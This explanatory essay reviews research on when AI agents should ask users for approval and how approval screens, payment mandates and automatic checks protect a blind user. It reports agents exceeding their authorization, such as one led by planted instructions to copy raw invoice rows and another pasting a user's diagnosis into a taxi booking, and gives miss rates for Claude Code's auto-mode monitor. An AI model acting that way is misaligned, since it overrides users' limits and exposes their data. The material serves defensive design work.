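The smallest useful case has two steps. Ruth's assistant enters the payee and amount for her gas bill, then sends the payment. Suppose C, D and R each take one unit of time and F is left out. The results below are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

Take a success rate of 0.8 for each step, and start after a successful check of the first step. Ruth will spend one unit checking the second. With probability 0.2 it is wrong, which costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo and puts her back in the same position. The expected time from this point is therefore

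V = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + V), which gives V = 1.75

If the assistant asks only at the end, the first error is in step one with probability 0.2 and in step two with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An error in step one takes one unit to find and two to redo, while an error in step two takes two to find and one to redo:

T(end only) = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + T) + 0.16 × (3 + 1.75), which gives T = 2.95

If it asks after both steps, an error in step one costs only one unit to find and one to redo, but Ruth has to make an extra check:

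T(both) = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (2 + T), which gives T = 3.5

| Chance that each step is right | Check at the end only | Check after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 0.8 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 |

The extra check wastes time when the steps are fairly reliable and saves time when they are not. With the times used here, the break-even point is a success rate of about 62%.

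The same thing happens in longer tasks. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule includes a check at nearly every step if the agent gets each step right at most 70% of the time. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. Even at that accuracy, about 15% of tasks would contain an error, which the user could not discover until the agent had finished.

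So the right schedule depends heavily on how good the agent is. Zhou and colleagues, who first posted their paper in October 2025, cite success rates for long tasks that are often between 30% and 60%. Those rates describe models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, so developers shouldn't use them to set a schedule today. A developer would have to measure the current agent's success rate on the user's own kind of task.

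Where the checks fall may matter less than how many there are. The researchers also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, and ran each one 5,000 times. When the steps were equally reliable, the best random schedule was only slightly slower than the calculated one. Position matters more when some steps are much riskier than others.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university, nearly all of them under 36, for sessions of about 15 minutes. The tasks were shopping, image editing and the video game Overcooked. The agents were simulations that replayed fixed steps, with mistakes copied from real agents. In the shopping task, for instance, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock.

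Every participant tried both schedules once in each of the three tasks (a within-subjects design). The mistake came at the same point in both trials of each pair. A seventh trial had no mistake, so that participants would not expect one every time.

Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.70 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred one check at the end.

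That is decent evidence that people supervising an unreliable agent like to be asked along the way. The average time saving over all tasks would be smaller than 13.54%, because all six trials in the comparison contained a mistake. The step success rates the researchers used imply that roughly a third of tasks would have no mistakes, and extra checks could only add time to those tasks.

The total also counts time when the user has nothing to do. Participants spent 78% of each trial waiting for the agent, 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing. Less waiting helps a user who sits and watches, but Ruth might prefer to make tea and come back to one question at the end, even if the job takes longer. The user may also be away when the agent stops. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes the wait for an absent person in the decision, and finds that an agent missing a detail should search for it a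 limited number of times before asking. If Ruth is free to answer in one hour out of four, chosen at random, the expected wait is four hours, which is acceptable for her gas bill but not for an ambulance request.

### When a mistake cannot be redone

A bigger problem for Ruth is that the formula measures only time. If the assistant enters the wrong account number and sends £84.20 to a stranger, the formula counts one unit of time for repeating the step but leaves out the lost money. A check at the end also comes after the money has gone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes this point about payments and sent messages, where a later check "records consent too late".

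Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They suggest extending the redo cost to cover money, distress and risk, and leave this to future work. In the two-step payment the extension is short. Let H be the harm, in units of time, each time the assistant sends a payment based on a wrong first step, and let *p* be the chance that each step is right. Comparing the two schedules again, the check before the payment is worth making when

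C < (1 − *p*) × D + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (R + H)

With every time cost set to 1, H has to exceed only 2.2 units to justify a check when *p* is 0.8, but about 97 units when *p* is 0.99. If a unit is ten seconds, the time the paper's simulation allows for a check in image editing, 97 units is about 16 minutes. Getting a payment back from a stranger would surely take Ruth longer than that. At 99%, an agent using the time-only formula would skip the check before the payment, but one that included even a modest estimate of the harm would make it.

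Adding harm to the model doesn't make every check worthwhile. An error in the second step, such as the bank's website submitting the payment twice, does its damage before a check under either schedule can catch it. Harm also matters little for steps that only read or draft something, so the agent could do those without stopping.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version of this idea on simulated tasks of 20 actions each. Its rule multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by the harm it would do, and also accounts for whether anyone can reverse the action. The agent can then go ahead, verify the action, try it in a safe copy or ask a person.

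| Rule for choosing which actions to examine | Tasks with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error only | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Chance of error × harm | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's full rule | 7.02% | 8.7% |

The gain came largely from choosing the response based on whether the action was reversible. When the researchers restricted CASEL to verifying actions, the harmful share rose to 15.53%. Multiplying chance by harm was slightly better than the full rule at preventing harm, but needed about 45% more human approvals.

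These figures rank the rules only under the simulation's assumptions. One is that a person who reviews an action removes 96% of the errors, which is optimistic for Ruth.

Instead of weighing harm against time, a developer can set fixed rules for when an agent must stop. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) penalizes both interruptions and wrong actions, but bars an agent from acting whenever it is unclear whether the user has authorized it. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Fixed rules suit Ruth's payments better than a formula, because a small mistake in estimating *p* makes a large difference. If the real chance of an error is 2% and the software estimates 1%, it will underestimate the expected harm by half. Her instruction never to pay more than £200 without asking could be a rule that applies whatever the software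 estimates. However, fixed rules also lead to more prompts, which raises the risk of habituation.

### When the user does not see the error

The formula also assumes that users recognize a mistake when they look at it. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. Some trials may have contained no error, so participants missed errors in at least one in eight of the trials that had them.

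After the user approves a result, the software marks every earlier step as correct, including any with errors she missed. If she later notices that something is wrong, the search for the cause starts after the last approved step, so it never reaches the missed error. Zhou and colleagues also propose raising the agent's estimated accuracy as it gets more steps right, so that it asks less often over time, but they did not test this. If the estimate relied on Ruth's approvals, every error she missed would count as a success and lead to fewer checks.

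Experience with computers does not remove the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

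In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 people and found a similar limit. The method more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they corrected them. People encountered fewer problematic actions with methods built around a plan, but they were not much better at stepping in when one appeared.

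If Ruth notices only half of the wrong details her assistant reads out, a check before the payment prevents only about half of the harm. At 99% reliability, the question is then justified only if the harm would be equivalent to losing at least roughly half an hour of her time, instead of 16 minutes. That is still a low threshold for a payment, but the check would miss half of the wrong first steps, so it could not be the only protection.

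Zhou and colleagues used average times but note that they could fit them to each user. Without a term for harm, doing so could work against blind users, who may take longer to check. In the two-step task at a success rate of 0.5, an extra check saves time for a user who needs one unit of time to confirm and one to inspect a step. If Ruth needs more than twice as long for both because she has to listen to everything, the formula drops the extra check. The agent would then ask her less often than a sighted user because checking is harder for her. It would be better to shorten what she has to hear.

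### Questions the user can answer

Users can answer some questions without judging the agent's work. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the agent stop when a choice depends on the user's preferences. The researchers first had four blind or low-vision people use an agent for their own web tasks for a week. In 13% of the requests it could carry out, the agent picked one of several suitable options without offering the user the choice. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours cost the same, but the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others.

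Morae examines the request and the screen at each step, and pauses when it finds a choice the user has not made. Ten blind and low-vision people completed more tasks with Morae than with a fully automatic version or OpenAI's Operator, and the options they ended up with matched their preferences better.

Ruth is much better able to answer this sort of question. She may not know whether the screen shows the right account number, but she knows which pharmacy she likes and whether she can wait until Thursday for a delivery. An agent that timed its pauses by error rates would not stop to ask about the sparkling water, because by its own standard it had made no mistake.

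Morae's questions would not catch a misread account number on Ruth's gas bill, though, because they are about her preferences, and the account number is a matter of fact. She still needs software that checks the number against last month's bill.

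## What to show: approval screens that state the consequence

An agent can ask for approval at the right moment and still leave out the fact the user needs to decide. Suppose Ruth has told her assistant, "Don't share details of my health with anyone but the surgery." She asks it to book a taxi to the hospital, and it pastes her whole appointment letter, including her diagnosis, into the notes for the driver. Then it asks, "Shall I send the booking to Station Taxis?" Ruth knows the firm and needs the taxi, so she says yes.

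*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens to see which ones helped people catch this kind of failure.

### An allowed step that completes a forbidden job

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one of the documents the agent reads lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file is wrong only because the agent made it from the raw invoice rows.

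Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because recognizing it requires relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A full log of the agent's steps would contain the evidence for both kinds, but to catch a cumulative violation, the user would have to notice an entry from several steps back and connect it with the file now waiting to be sent.

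Their alternative screen follows four principles:

1. Restate the user's own limit, word for word, so that she does not have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action, taking the tool, file and recipient from the software's records and not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after she approves, check again.
3. State the combined consequence of this action and the earlier steps that bear on it.
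4. Let her check every claim by opening the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

For the invoices, the screen quotes the user's limit at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and a note that the agent would send the attachment to the approved auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with her limit.

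A program outside the model supplies these facts by recording every tool call and tracking what each file came from. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the new file inherits the history of all three, even if the agent copied from only one. This keeps sensitive origins in the record, but it could also produce false alarms. Ruth's pickup time comes from the hospital letter, so a note to the driver containing only the time would carry the letter's history too.

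### Four screens and 960 decisions

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, acted as reviewers for an agent's requests. Each used one of the four screens (20 people per screen) and made 12 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each screen in the table included everything on the one above it, except the consequence screen, which reorganized the facts in the log without adding any.

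| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With the user's limit and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
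| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description like those in ordinary approval prompts. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Showing the log instead of the short description reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganizing the log around the consequence reduced them by another 8.3.

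That final improvement is uncertain. There were 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the consequence screen and 39 out of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. So the consequence screen may be much better than the log, or no better. They did not preregister the study and describe the analysis as exploratory. The evidence that the consequence screen saves time is slightly stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

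Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem ran through several linked steps, the consequence screen did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed for a long chain of steps, and suggest showing how each file led to the next.

People also turned down more legitimate requests as the screens became fuller. The proportion they refused rose from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the consequence screen. This looks like a small price when half of all requests are unsafe, but Ruth's assistant would presumably ask her for something unsafe far less often. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and the study's rates still apply:

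| | Unsafe requests approved, out of 10 | Legitimate requests refused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | about 82 |
| Consequence screen | 2.4 | about 140 |

Ruth would stop three more requests she didn't want, but she would also refuse 58 more that she did. That is worthwhile if the three are large payments to strangers and the 58 are purchases she can approve tomorrow instead, but not if many of the 58 are orders for her tablets. The real rates would probably differ, because people are more likely to approve requests out of habit when unsafe ones are rare.

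The study also reports no results for people who use screen readers, and its side-by-side layout of the history and the pending action would not help them.

### What software can stop before anyone has to decide

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring program without human participants. They ran two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on tasks in which planted text could mislead the agent. In one setting the software approved every action, and in the other it blocked any action that broke the user's limits or that it lacked the records to check against them.

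| | Unsafe actions carried out, 120 attacked runs | Legitimate tasks completed, 120 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no blocking | 52 | 104 |
| Llama, blocking | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen, no blocking | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen, blocking | 7 | 106 |

Blocking stopped almost nine in ten of the unsafe actions, but also prevented four legitimate tasks for each model. We can't compare this directly with the volunteers' decisions, because the sets of cases were different. It is still a good reason to let code decide whatever it can, especially for Ruth.

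The program needs two things that a real assistant may not have: a complete record of what the agent did, and the user's own limit in a form that code can compare with the action. When the researchers withheld some of the records, blocking every uncertain action cut completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Without the comparison to the user's limit, the program detected only 37.5% of cumulative violations, down from 86.2%, and its false alarms tripled. A general warning that an action involves "sensitive data" is therefore a poor substitute for Ruth's own instruction about her health.

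A consequence screen also gives people something new to rely on. Every statement on the screen was correct in the volunteers' test, but in real use the screen will omit any violation the program misses. Hossain and colleagues recognize that a confident, incomplete summary could cause the overreliance it should prevent, and they call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries. Such a study matters even more for Ruth than for the volunteers, because they could open the log entries behind a claim, while she would hear the evidence from the same assistant that made the claim.

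### A signed record of what may be bought

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, applies the principle of showing the exact action to shopping. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025) reported that more than 60 merchants and financial institutions backed it. Online payment systems are designed for a person who presses "buy" on a website she trusts. When an agent buys for her, the shop and the card company need other evidence that she agreed.

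AP2's evidence is a *mandate*, a structured record with a digital signature. Software signs the record by calculating a code from it and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one digit of the record has changed.

The 2025 version had three mandates, which *Agents of Commerce* describes as covering the terms of the purchase, its fulfilment and the authorization of payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The Checkout Mandate records what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate records the amount, the payee and the card or other means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. If Ruth is there to approve a purchase, it works like this:

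1. Her agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the finished order, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent writes the details into the two mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, an approval screen that runs on ordinary code and may not use a language model.
3. The trusted surface displays the details and checks who she is, for example by fingerprint. When she agrees, it signs both mandates.
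4. The company that holds her card details verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a token, a code that stands in for her card.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the order it signed, and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a short code calculated from the shop's order. If the agent swaps an item or changes the price after Ruth has agreed, the codes no longer match and the shop must reject the purchase. As in Wu's rule for payments, the model can propose a purchase but cannot alter what Ruth approved.

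AP2 also lets an agent buy something while the user is away. To allow this, she signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming one finished order. The limits can cover where the agent may shop, what it may buy, how much it may spend and how often. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent first to repeat back its understanding of her request. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop and the card's provider check them against her limits. In a worked example, the user gives the agent an hour to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9 from one shop, and the agent places an order for $199. A shop that is unsure whether its product fits the request can bring the user back to confirm.

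A budget in an open mandate is meant to prevent one kind of cumulative harm, a series of small purchases that together exceed what Ruth allowed. Whoever enforces it has to add up the earlier payments made under the same permission. But AP2's mandates do not track where information came from, so they would not have kept her hospital letter out of the taxi booking.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key approved this exact record, and that nobody has changed it since. That is useful if a shop sends the wrong goods or an agent alters an order. According to the specification, verified mandates can also serve as evidence of what the user "saw". That is too strong a claim in Ruth's case, because she may have put her finger on the sensor while the details were in print too small for her to read. The specification requires the trusted surface to obtain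 informed consent, but does not define how it must present the details to someone who can't see them.

The signature also doesn't prove that the record matches what she meant, because the agent writes the contents of the mandate. If she asks for 5 mg tablets and the agent enters 10 mg, she may approve the order without noticing. Every later check will then pass, because the shop compares the order with the mandate and not with her request. The misread gas bill had the same problem.

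The signature may not be Ruth's, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to get her consent on its own trusted surface and sign with the company's key. That may be enough for a shop, but if Ruth later disputes the purchase with that company, the record is the company's own statement that she agreed.

AP2 also leaves open who bears the loss. It supplies evidence that payment networks can use in a dispute, but its specification doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. Strong evidence could count against a dependent user. A bank might treat a valid mandate as proof that she knew what she was buying, and refuse a refund it would have given for an unexplained card payment.

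### Adoption in 2026

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it further. Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework for recording what a user authorized. At the same time, Google published version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases made while the user is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that the version number marks it as a pre-release.

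AP2 also has rivals, including OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol. Mastercard works with both, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard joins Google on new protocol*. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) reports an effort to make the competing systems work together. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 1 October 2026) advises merchants that there will probably be no single winner.

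AP2 has serious backing from the payments industry, but that is not evidence that many people shop this way, or that the approval screens work for those who do. If several protocols remain in use, Ruth may also see different approval screens, with different protections, depending on the shop.

### Reversible, checked or confirmed

Web designers have had a rule for consequential actions since long before AI agents. It belongs to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes to make websites usable by people with disabilities. W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* explains criterion 3.3.4, which applies to pages where users make legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete their stored data, or submit test answers. A page must meet at least one of three conditions:

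- **Reversible:** the user can undo the submission.
- **Checked:** the page checks what she entered for errors and lets her correct them.
- **Confirmed:** she can review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final.

The rule dates from an earlier edition of WCAG, and W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* explains that the existing criteria carried over essentially unchanged into the 2023 edition. W3C does not want a confirmation every time someone saves a document. A stricter, optional criterion, 3.3.6, extends the same three choices to every page where users submit information. One reason, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)*, is that people with disabilities may be more likely to make mistakes, or may not notice them.

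Unlike an approval screen or a signed mandate, the rule gives the user a way out if her first answer is wrong. But it assumes that she fills in the page herself. An online pharmacy could comply with an excellent confirmation page, and Ruth would still have no protection if her assistant clicked through it without telling her what was on it. For the rule to serve its purpose, the assistant has to pass the review on to her.

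Meeting just one condition may also be too little for Ruth. W3C defines an input error as missing information or a value outside the required format or range, so a page can check an order for 10 mg tablets and find nothing wrong even though she takes 5 mg. Asking her to confirm the order helps only if she recognizes the mistake, and she can undo it only if she finds out in time. W3C's *[DRAFT] Error prevention* gives the example of a shop that lets customers cancel for 24 hours, which is no help if the wrong tablets arrive after two days. Her assistant would do better to combine all three conditions by comparing the order with her prescription, asking her about it, and reading back the pharmacy's own confirmation while she can still cancel.

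### Rewriting the tablet order

Suppose the assistant has now read the strength on Ruth's box and is ready to reorder. A vague prompt might be:

> "Shall I reorder your tablets?"

Ruth can only guess what she would be agreeing to. The question would sound the same if the assistant had picked the wrong strength or a pharmacy across town. It also gives her no way to correct a detail, so it would fall short of W3C's "confirmed" option. A better version states the exact action:

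> "Shall I order 28 amlodipine tablets, 5 milligrams, from Hill Street Pharmacy, for £3.50 with delivery?"

This is roughly what the volunteers had when they saw the exact details of an action but neither the user's limit nor the history, and they still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. Suppose the assistant ordered a box on Monday, and Ruth once told it not to order more until the last lot had come. Everything in the improved prompt is true, but she could still end up with two boxes. An adequate prompt would begin with that problem:

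> "You told me, 'Don't order more until the last lot has come.' I ordered a box on Monday, and I have no record that it arrived. If it hasn't, this would be a second box on its way. Has Monday's box come?"

The prompt repeats Ruth's limit in her own words and tells her what the new order would lead to. It is also honest about what the assistant does not know. It ends with a question she can answer by looking in the bag from the pharmacy, so she does not have to judge the assistant's work. If she asks how it knows about Monday, it can read her the pharmacy's confirmation email. If she says the box has come, the assistant continues:

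> "The next order is 28 amlodipine tablets, 5 milligrams each, from Hill Street Pharmacy, for £3.50 including delivery. That matches your prescription. You can cancel until six this evening. Say 'order', 'change' or 'no'."

Splitting the prompt means Ruth never has to remember more than a few facts at once. Ordinary code should fill in both parts from stored records, hold the order until she approves it, and check that nothing has changed between her answer and the purchase. If no earlier order is outstanding that month, the code can skip to the second part.

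Nobody has tested this wording. A useful test would have people with low vision listen to a long series of mostly correct orders and approve or reject each one. The researchers would then count how many wrong orders they stopped and how many correct ones they refused.

The assistant also needs a plan in case Monday's box has not come. If it obeys Ruth's instruction and orders nothing, a parcel lost in the post could leave her without her tablets. It should tell her how many days' supply she has left, if it knows, and offer to contact the pharmacy about the missing box.

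## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what people do when asked many times

A clear prompt about Ruth's tablets helps only if she still listens to it after several months. The best recent figures on how people answer repeated prompts come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on their computers. By default, it used to ask permission before each of these actions. In August 2026, Anthropic published data on how people had answered, to explain why Claude Code would stop asking.

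### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99 in 100 were safe and wanted, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but thinks a rate this high means many people approve commands without reading them.

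People are much more critical of plans, in which Claude outlines the work it intends to do, than of single commands. They reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands.

Many users have also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An assistant that asks too often can therefore leave people with less protection than one that asks rarely. If Ruth's assistant wore her out with questions and offered an "always allow" setting, she might well turn it on.

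### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automatic check that decides whether an action may go ahead.

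The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. The published totals also give the overlap:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed every command the check allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the check stopped alone.

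People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest, which could explain some of the fall. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

The result also calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when people let Claude work longer without interruption. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

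The testers also had nothing to lose. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an older experiment in which Schechter and colleagues gave people a banking task with increasingly alarming signs that it was unsafe. Two-thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, but only a third of those using their own passwords did. If a real stake had also halved the testers' approvals, from 86.4% to about 43%, they would have caught about 57% of the commands. This estimate is rough because it draws on a different task, but it is still far below 89%.

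Weaker evidence from real projects points the same way. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

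Lay users would probably do worse than professional testers at reading commands, but Ruth's assistant would not show her commands. It would show requests such as "Pay £84.20 to your gas supplier", which she can understand without technical knowledge but cannot check because she cannot see the bill. People may also catch more when they expect trouble, which could be why even the barest prompt did better in the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues. So 13.6% is not a usable estimate for Ruth. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to her, because other researchers have found it with quite different prompts.

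### Why people stop noticing

Habituation also happens away from computers. When something appears repeatedly, the brain compares it with a stored model of what came before and responds less if the two match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

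In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the process for longer. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they looked at warnings. Attention fell during each session and recovered partly overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth.

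Their second experiment is closer to Ruth's situation. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. They had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on the rule. When the warning always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Yet they saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, and Ruth could easily hear that many questions in a day.

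Habituation can also spread from harmless messages to important ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had people sort pictures of Batman and click "continue" on a progress notice after each one. Some saw a security warning after their first picture, and others after 14 notices. The second group paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often, although they had never seen it before. To test whether fatigue explained this, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and concluded that it did not. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notices.

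This is awkward for a voice assistant, because it asks every question in the same voice and usually gets the same answer. If Ruth says yes to "Shall I read the next letter?" ten times a morning, she gets into the habit of saying yes and will answer "Shall I send the payment?" the same way. The assistant could read the next letter without asking and keep yes-or-no questions for things that matter.

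Habits people formed with other dialogs affect how they answer consent dialogs. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more it looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent.

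### Warnings that people heed

People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. The table gives the share that people clicked past.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
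| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were nearly always right. The third often appeared because a harmless site had set up its security badly, so people had more reason to dismiss it. Chrome also repeated it on every visit, while Firefox by default saved a user's decision to accept a site. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this repetition made Chrome users pay less attention, but they could not separate its effect from those of other differences between the browsers.

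A permission prompt in a coding agent resembles the third kind. It appears because an action belongs to a general category, such as running a command, and the action is nearly always fine. Ruth would have more reason to listen to a prompt that came only when something was unusual.

The browser data also give mixed evidence about expertise, and no reason to expect it to protect people from habit. In Firefox, Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked past 18.2% of harmful-software warnings, while Windows users clicked past 7.1%. In Chrome, Windows users clicked past a larger share of these warnings than Linux users did.

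Design can recover some of the lost attention. In the three-week phone experiment, a second group saw warnings that kept changing in appearance. At the end, they rejected 76% of risky apps, compared with 55% for the group with the fixed design. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried a more forceful method, in which the risky button didn't work until people had waited for the key information to appear letter by letter or had done something with it, such as retyping it. Refusing was never slower. The researchers then showed people the same dialog many times before putting essential information in a previously irrelevant field. With the researchers' preferred designs, people were two to three times as likely to notice this information the first time it appeared.

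Changing colours and animations would not help Ruth. Constantly changing the order of a spoken prompt might even hurt, because a familiar order makes it easier to pick out the amount. Asking her to repeat the amount, the spoken equivalent of retyping, looks more promising. She would have to say "eighty-four pounds" instead of "yes", which she can do only if she has heard the figure. That would help her notice a bill for £840. It would not help if the assistant had misread the bill, since she would repeat the wrong amount. None of these experiments used speech, so the idea still needs testing.

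### An automatic check in place of the question

Anthropic chose to ask users for permission less often by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except where people had already chosen a different setting. On 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, to take effect the following week. But the published data cover only Claude Code, and people use the other apps for much more than programming. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

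Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the check, which at that point worked as follows:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the current project, go ahead without it. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. A second model examines every other action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read.
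3. It first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons about it at greater length.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The second model does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot persuade it to approve. It also does not receive what the agent has read, which keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted in a web page or document.

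Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorized actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

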